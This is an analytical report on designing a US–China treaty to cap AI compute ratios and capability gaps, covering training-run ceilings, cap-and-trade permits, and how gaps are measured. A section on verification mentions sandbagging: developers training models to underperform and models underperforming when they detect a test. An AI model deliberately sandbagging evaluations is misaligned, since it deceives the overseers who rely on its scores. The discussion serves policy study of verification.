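For the ratio to fall from 5 to 2, the leader has to grow more slowly than the follower. If the leader's compute stays fixed while the follower's doubles every year, the follower has to grow from 1 unit to 2.5, which takes log₂(2.5), or about 1.3 years. If the leader may still grow by 50% a year, the ratio takes about 3.2 years to fall to 2.

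| Year | Both double | Leader stands still, follower doubles | Leader grows 50%, follower doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 1 (ratio 5) | 5 and 1 (ratio 5) | 5 and 1 (ratio 5) |
| 1 | 10 and 2 (ratio 5) | 5 and 2 (ratio 2.5) | 7.5 and 2 (ratio 3.8) |
| 2 | 20 and 4 (ratio 5) | 5 and 4 (ratio 1.3) | 11.3 and 4 (ratio 2.8) |
| 3 | 40 and 8 (ratio 5) | 5 and 8 (ratio 0.6) | 16.9 and 8 (ratio 2.1) |

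A freeze on the leader would need an end date, because by the third year the follower would be well ahead. The freeze would also achieve nothing if the follower couldn't build or buy enough chips to double its stock, and export controls may prevent it from doing so. The leader could reach a ratio of 2 at once by handing over one of its five units, which would leave 4 and 2. It may lose less that way than under the freeze, which would make it give up growth to 12.5 units.

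The ratio between two sides' compute usually matters more than the absolute gap. In Powell's model of war, as simplified earlier, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined resources. A 5 to 1 lead therefore gives the leader an 83% chance of winning and a 2 to 1 lead gives it 67%, however many chips there are in total. Absolute amounts matter for projects that need a fixed amount of compute. If the leader had 5 units, the follower had 1, and both stocks doubled every year, the leader could start a 10-unit project after one year and the follower after 3.3 years.

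The delay between those dates depends on the growth rate. The world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. At that rate, the follower in the example would reach the leader's present stock in about 16 months. Under a limit of one doubling a year, it would need 28 months. An equal limit on growth therefore keeps the ratio the same but lengthens the leader's head start by a year. The follower isn't necessarily worse off, because the leader also does less computing in each of those months. But the leader gains an extra year for work that the limit doesn't slow, such as building factories or fielding weapons it has already designed.

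### Ceilings on training runs

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty to set a global cap on compute. The draft banned AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and required governments to regulate anything above 10²¹. The parties would review the upper threshold at least once a year, because developers would need less and less compute to build a dangerous system. The treaty defined "algorithmic improvement" but did not restrict it.

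In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a far more detailed draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it before researchers knew how to make it safe. They wrote the draft to stop everyone from building it, possibly for decades, not to keep two rivals level.

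| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Legal only in declared facilities that are open to inspection |

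The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed need about a week for 10²² FLOP and about two years for 10²⁴. A developer with a single undeclared cluster of legal size would therefore reach the forbidden level only slowly. The draft forbids linking several such clusters or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

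The lower limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall the downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

The ceiling is slightly below what companies were using in 2025. For instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. They also allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

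The most intrusive rules concern research. Scher and colleagues argue that if an agreement limited only computing power, AI would keep improving through better algorithms. Their draft agreement therefore forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Training runs that need approval may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but say they see no way to avoid it.

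They also accept that the agreement gives up the American lead in technology, though it would do so only in part. The draft tracks chips and controls how people use them, but its training thresholds don't restrict how many copies of an existing model a country may run. A country with five times as many chips as another could still automate far more of its economy. In the terms of Sytsma's model, the agreement would limit the gap in quality but leave the gap in deployment mostly unrestricted. A follower that feared being outgrown would be only partly reassured.

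### Why a fixed ceiling erodes

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed compute ceiling permits better models every year. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a lot. Ho's team found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. In January 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year.

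Later in 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found much slower progress in small models. They tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale and surveyed the literature on others. They could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, while Ho's estimate implies about 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from improvements that help mainly in large training runs. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year.

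A drafter would have to set very different ceilings depending on who is right:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can match DeepSeek-V3 | Ceiling needed after three years to keep ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 years | 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 1 year | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 4-fold | 9.5 months | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, new algorithms undermine a low ceiling less than a high one, because developers confined to small runs gain less from them. But all of these estimates come from a period when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems that did much of this research might find improvements faster, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop before such systems exist.

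Progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho's figures, the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's draft gives the head of the coalition's technical body an emergency power to change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

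This arrangement has a weakness. If the two governments can't agree, the old threshold stays, and with each year of deadlock it permits more capable systems. A party that wanted a looser limit could get one just by withholding its consent. It would be safer to have the ceiling fall automatically:

> On 1 January each year, the ceiling on training runs falls to one third of its previous level, unless both parties have agreed on another figure by 1 December. By 1 October each year, the technical body shall report how much compute the best known methods need to match a reference model.

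The "one third" in this clause is a placeholder. If the true gain were 1.5-fold a year, the ceiling after three years would be eight times lower than necessary, and the agreement would forbid a good deal of harmless work. If the gain were 4-fold, the ceiling after three years would permit systems that would have required about 2.4 times the original ceiling to train at the start of the agreement. An automatic cut is probably still better than an automatic freeze, because both parties have a reason to agree on a correction when the cut is too deep.

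The annual measurement would miss methods that one party kept secret. Plan A, a 2026 proposal, would help by making AI research public. Even with perfect measurement, the ceiling can't keep falling for very long. If the limit of 16 H100-equivalents on undeclared clusters also fell threefold each year, it would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually need monitoring, and they doubt that this is possible. So a falling ceiling without limits on research might work for a few years, but not for the decades they have in mind.

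Algorithms also affect the ratio of effective compute between two countries. Suppose an agreement limits the leader to twice as many chips as the follower, but the leader's algorithms are one year ahead and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The leader then has the equivalent of six times the follower's compute for training.

### Plan A and its permits

Plan A's main numerical limit is on growth. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, but it also predicts what would follow if governments adopted the plan.

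In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would otherwise have taken over AI research completely. Progress then slows, almost stops in the mid-2030s once AI matches the best human experts, and leads to superintelligence in 2040. Meanwhile, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the compute they have built since it began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at between 5% and 20%.

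The deal in Plan A limits growth through cap-and-trade, which governments have long used against pollution. The government sets a total and issues permits that add up to it. Companies can trade the permits, so they go to whoever will pay most. In Plan A, the permits cover AI chips and robots. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay a dividend to their citizens.

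*Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, quotes the main figures. The participating countries hold their production of robots and compute to "only" fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. That amount of compute is 500 times the placeholder ceiling in the clause drafted earlier.

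80,000 Hours summarises the limit differently, as one doubling a year "via compute cap-and-trade". That seems to describe a limit on compute, but fourfold growth is two doublings a year. One doubling fits the economy much better, since American output in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Most likely, fourfold growth is the rule for chips and robots, and near-doubling is the effect on the economy. The difference matters to a drafter because, over five years, one doubling a year allows a 32-fold increase in compute, while two allow a 1,024-fold increase.

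Fourfold growth is also faster than the 3.3-fold growth of recent years, so the limit would restrict nobody today. In the scenario, it starts to matter once AI and robots can build chip factories and more robots much faster than people can. Slowing chip production now would require a lower limit, and a limit of one doubling a year would cut growth severely.

If both countries quadruple their chips every year, the ratio between them doesn't change. In Plan A, the follower catches up mainly because research is public and the deal forbids rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability. The national caps could also narrow the gap in chips, but only if the parties set them closer together than the two countries' existing chip stocks.

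The trading rules could undo such a compromise. Suppose the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and the Chinese cap is 2.5 billion, a ratio of 2. If American companies bought half a billion permits from Chinese ones, the totals would become 5.5 billion and 2 billion, and the ratio would rise to 2.75. The world total would not change. That would be acceptable in a scheme like the one in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which would limit AI computation to cut emissions, because the effect on the climate depends on the total. A treaty about relative advantage would have to keep permits within each country or limit how many could cross the border.

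### Dividing the total between two countries

An agreement also has to set the size of each national cap. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot caps will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide them between China and the United States. Caps based on the number of robots each country already had would preserve China's lead, and the United States would object. China's lead would shrink if the caps were based on population. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

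With chips, the positions are reversed. The United States is ahead, so it would gain from caps based on existing stocks. China has about four times as many people, so it would gain from caps based on population. Each government would therefore probably argue for one principle on chips and the other on robots. They might agree to base both sets of caps on existing stocks, but that would preserve each country's lead and so do little to limit advantage.

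A treaty also has to specify which country's cap a chip counts against. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their AI compute in other countries. These chips tend to be in large clusters, so they make up about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the treaty counted rented chips against the cap of the country where they were located, China could have 25% more compute than its ceiling allowed. These estimates can change a lot. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third.

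The clause drafted earlier deals with part of this problem by counting chips in third countries against the quota of the party whose companies use them. But it counts every chip on American soil against the American quota, so a Chinese company could rent a data centre in Virginia and gain compute while using up part of that quota. Counting every chip against the quota of the party whose companies use it, wherever it is, would be more consistent. The definition of a Chinese user could follow the American export rule of 16 November, which covers companies whose ultimate parents are Chinese and intermediaries that knowingly serve them.

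### Compute for research and compute for customers

AI companies use their chips to train models and run experiments, but also to serve customers. A limit could cover only the compute used to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that a cap then limit the share that goes to capabilities research.

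In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. After the change, it uses 19% for capabilities research and 51% for customers, with more left over for safeguards and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

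A percentage cap that applies to both countries has the same drawback as an equal limit on growth. If the leader has 5 units of compute and the follower has 1, capping research at 15% of compute leaves the leader 0.75 units and the follower 0.15, which is still a ratio of 5 to 1. If only the leader accepts the cap and the follower keeps using 64% of its compute for research, the follower has 0.64 units to the leader's 0.75, and the leader's advantage in research compute almost disappears.

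This matters because the United States might well go first. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says this would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and steal American algorithms. But this probably gives the United States only limited protection against being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That company would then take the lead, though it might well advance more slowly without a better American model to copy.

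Slower research also leaves more compute for customers, which could enlarge the leader's economic advantage. More firms could use AI, and the revenue would pay for more chips, which is one way an early lead compounds in Sytsma's model. A follower that worried mainly about a sudden breakthrough in AI research might welcome the change, but one that worried about the leader's economy outgrowing its own would have some reason to oppose it. It is possible to support the proposal without caring about that second worry. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour moving resources away from the riskiest research if AI begins to automate its own development dangerously, and they also recommend extending the American lead over China.

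A treaty would need a careful boundary between research and customer use, or a company could reclassify much of its research as customer use. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing what worked. While a model attempts a problem, the chips do much the same thing as when they serve a customer. A company can also train new models on the answers it has produced for customers. Larsen and Dean's example reports the compute for those answers separately, as 2% of the compute for customers.

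### Whether a count-and-cap limit fits AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons, and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. They say the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They add that the inputs don't lend themselves to inspections or ceilings either. According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the authors.

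The argument is strong against terms that depend on what AI is used for. An inspector who finds a data centre full of chips can't tell from the chips whether they will help design drugs or missiles, and their use can change from one day to the next. A treaty that banned "military compute" would immediately face this problem. A limit on the total number of chips avoids it, because every chip counts however it is used. But such a limit is harder to accept than a cap on missiles, because it also covers civilian chips.

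The claim that the inputs can't be capped is weaker. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules with US regulation of addictive medicines. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as drug manufacturers and pharmacies already do. The blog's author is not neutral, since he says in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his writing went into the plan.

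The United States has written national limits on chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have capped exports of compute to a middle tier of countries and required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But the rule shows that officials could define such limits in terms they expected companies to follow.

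Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict American controls on chips, cloud access, software and skilled people, including controls on "the chips already in the wild". A government can't enforce controls on existing chips without knowing fairly well where those chips are. They reply, in effect, that people evade the controls, and they cite Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, and smuggling through Singapore. But evasion would weaken one-sided controls as well as a treaty, and under one-sided controls China has no obligation to let anyone inspect its data centres.

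Their underlying disagreement with supporters of a cap is about who should be ahead. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and that it would cheat. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also argues for tighter controls, which it says could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A limit on the leader's advantage does help the follower, as intended, so the leader will want something in return. But the leader's bargaining position may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints in the supply of chips and related technology have a half-life of five to ten years. A leader that believed this would have reason to negotiate while it could still offer to relax its controls.

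## Limiting the gap in AI capability

A party that kept to every limit on chips could still pull ahead with better algorithms. A drafter could try to close that loophole by limiting the capability lead itself, meaning how far one party's best AI is ahead of the other's:

> Neither party's best AI system may be more than six months ahead of the other's.

A leader is six months ahead if its rival's best system today only matches the best system the leader had six months ago. The six-month cap is a placeholder, but most recent estimates put the American lead over China at six to eight months, so the cap might restrict the United States from the first day.

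A clause limiting the capability gap covers software as well as hardware, and the parties don't have to revise it when someone finds a better algorithm. Both sides could advance as fast as they liked, provided their capabilities stayed close. But they would first have to agree on which systems to compare, how to compare them, and what the leader must do when it gets too far ahead.

### Which systems count, and what the leader has to do

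Released models are the easiest to compare, but a leader could satisfy a cap based on them by delaying its releases. American companies already hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the usual estimate of the American lead for this reason. The article also argues that longer delays would preserve or widen the true gap, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. The follower could therefore end up worse off even as the official gap shrank.

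A company can also use an unreleased model to develop the next one. A serious clause would have to count every system that a party's companies or government agencies have trained, so each side would have to disclose models it has not announced.

When the gap is too wide, the leader can either wait or help the follower. If the leader is nine months ahead and the agreement caps the gap at six, the leader could stop training more capable systems for three months while the follower catches up. But the follower might slow down too if it relies on the leader's work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

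For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that anyone planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. If the follower progressed half as fast without new American models to copy, the wait in the example would be six months instead of three.

Helping the follower is quicker, because the leader can share a model or the methods behind it without stopping its own work. But the follower would also receive any dangerous capabilities the model has, such as the ability to break into computer networks.

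A gap can also widen because the follower slows down, just as a compute ratio can change when the smaller party retires old chips. It would be unfair to hold the leader in breach for that. The clause should instead say that a wide gap triggers a duty, such as halting large training runs, and that the leader is in breach only if it fails to perform that duty.

### What the published estimates compare

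Several organisations already estimate the capability gap between American and Chinese models, or publish figures that people take for estimates of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

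The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents the result as a gap between China and the United States. Stanford University's AI Index expresses the gap as a percentage rather than in months, according to Business Today (2026).

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
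|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023, on many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Best publicly released American and Chinese models, in five fields, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026, on many tests | 4 months on average |
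| Stanford, in Business Today | Top American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |

The figures for open models don't measure the gap between the two countries, since Alibaba has kept its Qwen3-Max model closed and OpenAI has published an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because many of the best open models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* moves from one to the other, starting from Mozilla's estimate that open models were three to six months behind in September and then suggesting that the gap between Eastern and Western models could grow to nine months.

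The same article, from late November 2026, reports a more direct comparison by Epoch AI, which put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put China's lag behind the United States at six and a half months.

A few weeks before CAISI put the gap at eight months, Stanford's report concluded that the gap in performance had "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure similar to Stanford's, around 3% in October. A small percentage can still represent many months, because a few points near the top of a test may take a long time to gain. Under a cap, though, each government could cite a respectable source for the figure it preferred.

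### How much the choice of tests matters

CAISI uses a method from the study of school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates how capable the models are and how difficult the tasks are from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales capability so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than twelve times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

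This overall score depends on which tasks CAISI includes and how it weights them. It gives the five fields equal weight, but a government could reasonably argue that cyber skill matters more than mathematics. The gap between the two models varies a lot from test to test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
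| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics test is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything on it. Even a much better model can hardly score higher, so the gap seems to disappear. If an agreement fixed its tests on the day of signing, the measured gap would shrink as AI improved, whatever the true gap was.

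Developers can also choose flattering tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its model matched American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests the gap was eight months. Moonshot, another Chinese company, presented its Kimi K3 in July 2026 as close to the best American models, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) covered only the model's cyber skills and found a large gap. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

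CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, which left less room to choose favourable ones, and it included tests that developers had not been able to train on. But CAISI is not neutral, since its work supports an official effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". China would be unlikely to accept its judgement on whether the United States was too far ahead.

A joint testing body would be more acceptable. Each government could write half of the tasks in secret, and the body could use each task once and then publish it. Access to the models would be harder to arrange. The British and American evaluators could download Kimi K3, but the American models they tested were closed, and they tested them with the safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Under a treaty, Chinese evaluators would want to test those models the same way, and the US government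 would have to decide whether to let them use American models with no restrictions on hacking.

### Whether the error is smaller than the gap

Even well-chosen tests give imprecise results. METR, an American non-profit, measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. At the recent pace of roughly one doubling every four months, the interval covers about 11 months of progress, which is more than most estimates of the American lead.

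This is an especially bad case, because METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A comparison between two models can also be more precise than either score alone. For instance, if the tasks are easier than METR thought, both scores will be too high, and subtracting one from the other will cancel much of the error.

How much cancels depends on how far the two errors move together. If each score has an error of e months and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the error in the gap is:

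e√(2(1 − ρ))

METR's interval is equivalent to an error of about 5.4 months either way. If the rival's score had an unrelated error of the same size, the error in the gap would be 7.6 months. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 5.4 months, the same as for a single model, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would be 2.4 months. So comparing two models reduces the error only if most of it is shared. Some of the error won't be shared, because one developer may have trained its model on tasks similar to those in the test when the other hadn't.

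Epoch AI's index gives a more typical example. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 152.0 (interval 148.8 to 157.2), and DeepSeek-V3.2, released the same month, scored 144.6 (interval 141.0 to 147.2). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 7.4-point difference equals a little over six months of progress. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12 months. Shared errors would narrow this range.

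Converting points to months causes a further problem. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months, but Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months. The two figures can differ because the leading score rises in jumps. Soon after a jump, the follower may be many points behind a score that the leader reached only recently. A treaty would have to specify which calculation to use.

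The agreement would also have to specify how certain the testers must be that the leader has exceeded the cap. Suppose the cap is six months and 90% of measurements fall within four months of the true gap. If any measurement above six months counts as a breach, a leader that is really five months ahead will appear to exceed the cap about a third of the time. To be more confident, the testers might require a measurement above ten months, but then a leader that is really eight months ahead would be missed about four times in five.

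A cap set in months will also permit a larger gap in ability if AI progress speeds up. If time horizons double every four months, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival can. If they double every two months, the same lead lets it handle tasks eight times as long. A cap set in points would avoid this, but the parties would have to stop anyone from changing the scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes a widely used ranking, recently revised its method, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on some of the tests it added.

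### When both sides want low scores

AI companies normally want high scores, which attract customers and investors. A cap on the gap would give both governments a reason to prefer low ones. The leader would want its systems to look weaker to stay within the limit, and the follower would want its own to look weaker too, because a wider gap would oblige the leader to wait or help.

A developer can train a model to underperform on certain tasks, or set up the test so that the model never shows its full ability. A model might also underperform without being told to, if it detects a test. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than high scores, which are hard to achieve without that ability.

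A party would find it harder to hold back its models' performance in tests if the other side's experts could try to get the best possible results from them, or if the scores were compared with how well the models do in ordinary work. Neither check helps with a model that a party has hidden altogether. If the leader has a secret system a year more advanced than its declared one, the measured gap can be wrong by a year however good the tests are.

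A more workable clause would take account of these difficulties:

> Every three months, a joint body shall compare the most capable systems of each party, released or not, using tests that both parties helped write. If it finds with 90% confidence that one party is more than six months ahead, that party shall not begin any training run above the size in Annex A until the gap is six months or less or the parties agree on another remedy. A party is in breach if it conceals a system, obstructs a test, makes a system perform below its ability, or begins a forbidden run.

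The parties can recognise a forbidden run fairly easily if they can monitor data centres. The rest of the clause depends on a measurement that could be wrong by several months. The clause would probably catch a two-year lead, but it couldn't reliably keep two rivals within six months of each other.

### Publishing the research instead

Plan A tries to narrow the gap, without measuring it, through what it calls total research transparency. The United States and China would let each other, and everyone else, see nearly all AI research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that transparency is the plan's second principle, after buying time.

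A METR employee writing on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes this as letting anyone see the training code, model designs and experimental results that a company's own researchers can see, and run the same experiments. The trained models and customers' data would stay under guard. A follower would therefore learn how to build the leader's best system but would have to train its own copy on its own chips.

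Publication would remove most of the lead that comes from secret algorithms, but not the lead that comes from compute. In the earlier example, where the leader has twice as many chips and better algorithms, publication would cut the leader's advantage in effective compute from sixfold to twofold.

Two published estimates suggest how many months of lead a compute advantage gives. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, which distillation cuts in half. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, a twofold advantage gives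 a lead of three to seven months. The parties could therefore get something close to a cap on capability by limiting the ratio of chips and publishing their research, without agreeing on tests.

Publication would also make other rules easier to enforce. A METR employee describes how much AI companies' secrecy hindered METR's recent review of the risk that the companies might lose control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance, wait for official answers and then negotiate over what it could publish. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. With open research, rival companies and independent scientists could examine the work themselves and object at once.

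The same writer calls the proposal a "very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would willingly give up much of its lead over China. The writer expects a more limited arrangement based on independent auditors.

Openness also creates a security risk, because anyone running a secret AI project could use the published research. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it expects a secret project either to be discovered or to have too little compute to get far. A party could also publish most of its work but withhold its best method, which its rival would find much harder to notice than an undeclared data centre.

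### The case for keeping the lead

Many people in Washington want the gap between American and Chinese AI to grow. In its May 2026 paper on what the world could look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close because of their talent, loopholes in American export controls, and distillation. In one of the paper's two outcomes, the United States defends its lead in compute. In the other, China stays level and, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* puts it, authoritarian regimes set the rules.

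Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gives a safety reason for wanting the US lead over China to be "as large as possible". He argues that if China refuses to slow down, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. With a seven-month lead, for example, the United States could pause for up to seven months to make its systems safer. This argument is strong when there is no agreement, but under an agreement that slowed both sides, the United States would need the lead mainly as insurance against cheating.

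David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed slowing down because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a committee of Congress that the United States must keep its edge in the best models (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). But he called export controls a partial solution, because they slow China in the short term while pushing it to build its own chip industry.

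ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as beyond question. The company also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

A cap on the capability gap has to specify how large a lead is allowed, but supporters of an American lead rarely say how large it should be. When Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American anxiety often comes from Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If officials keep finding new reasons to feel threatened,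 no measured lead will be large enough for them to accept a limit.

Some of their concerns are reasonable. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable model than about using AI throughout the economy, including in factories and robots. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about weapons, arguing that a slightly weaker model that pilots drones may matter more than a better one that answers customers' questions. A cap on the best model would restrict the United States where it is strongest but would not limit the uses of AI in which China may be ahead. Washington could fairly ask for a limit on something else in return.

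### Whether any gap would suit both sides

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the American newsletter writer Friedman doubts that the American and Chinese governments could agree on a gap. Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but Washington is likely to reject a deal for those same reasons. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman concludes that better verification can't help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both.

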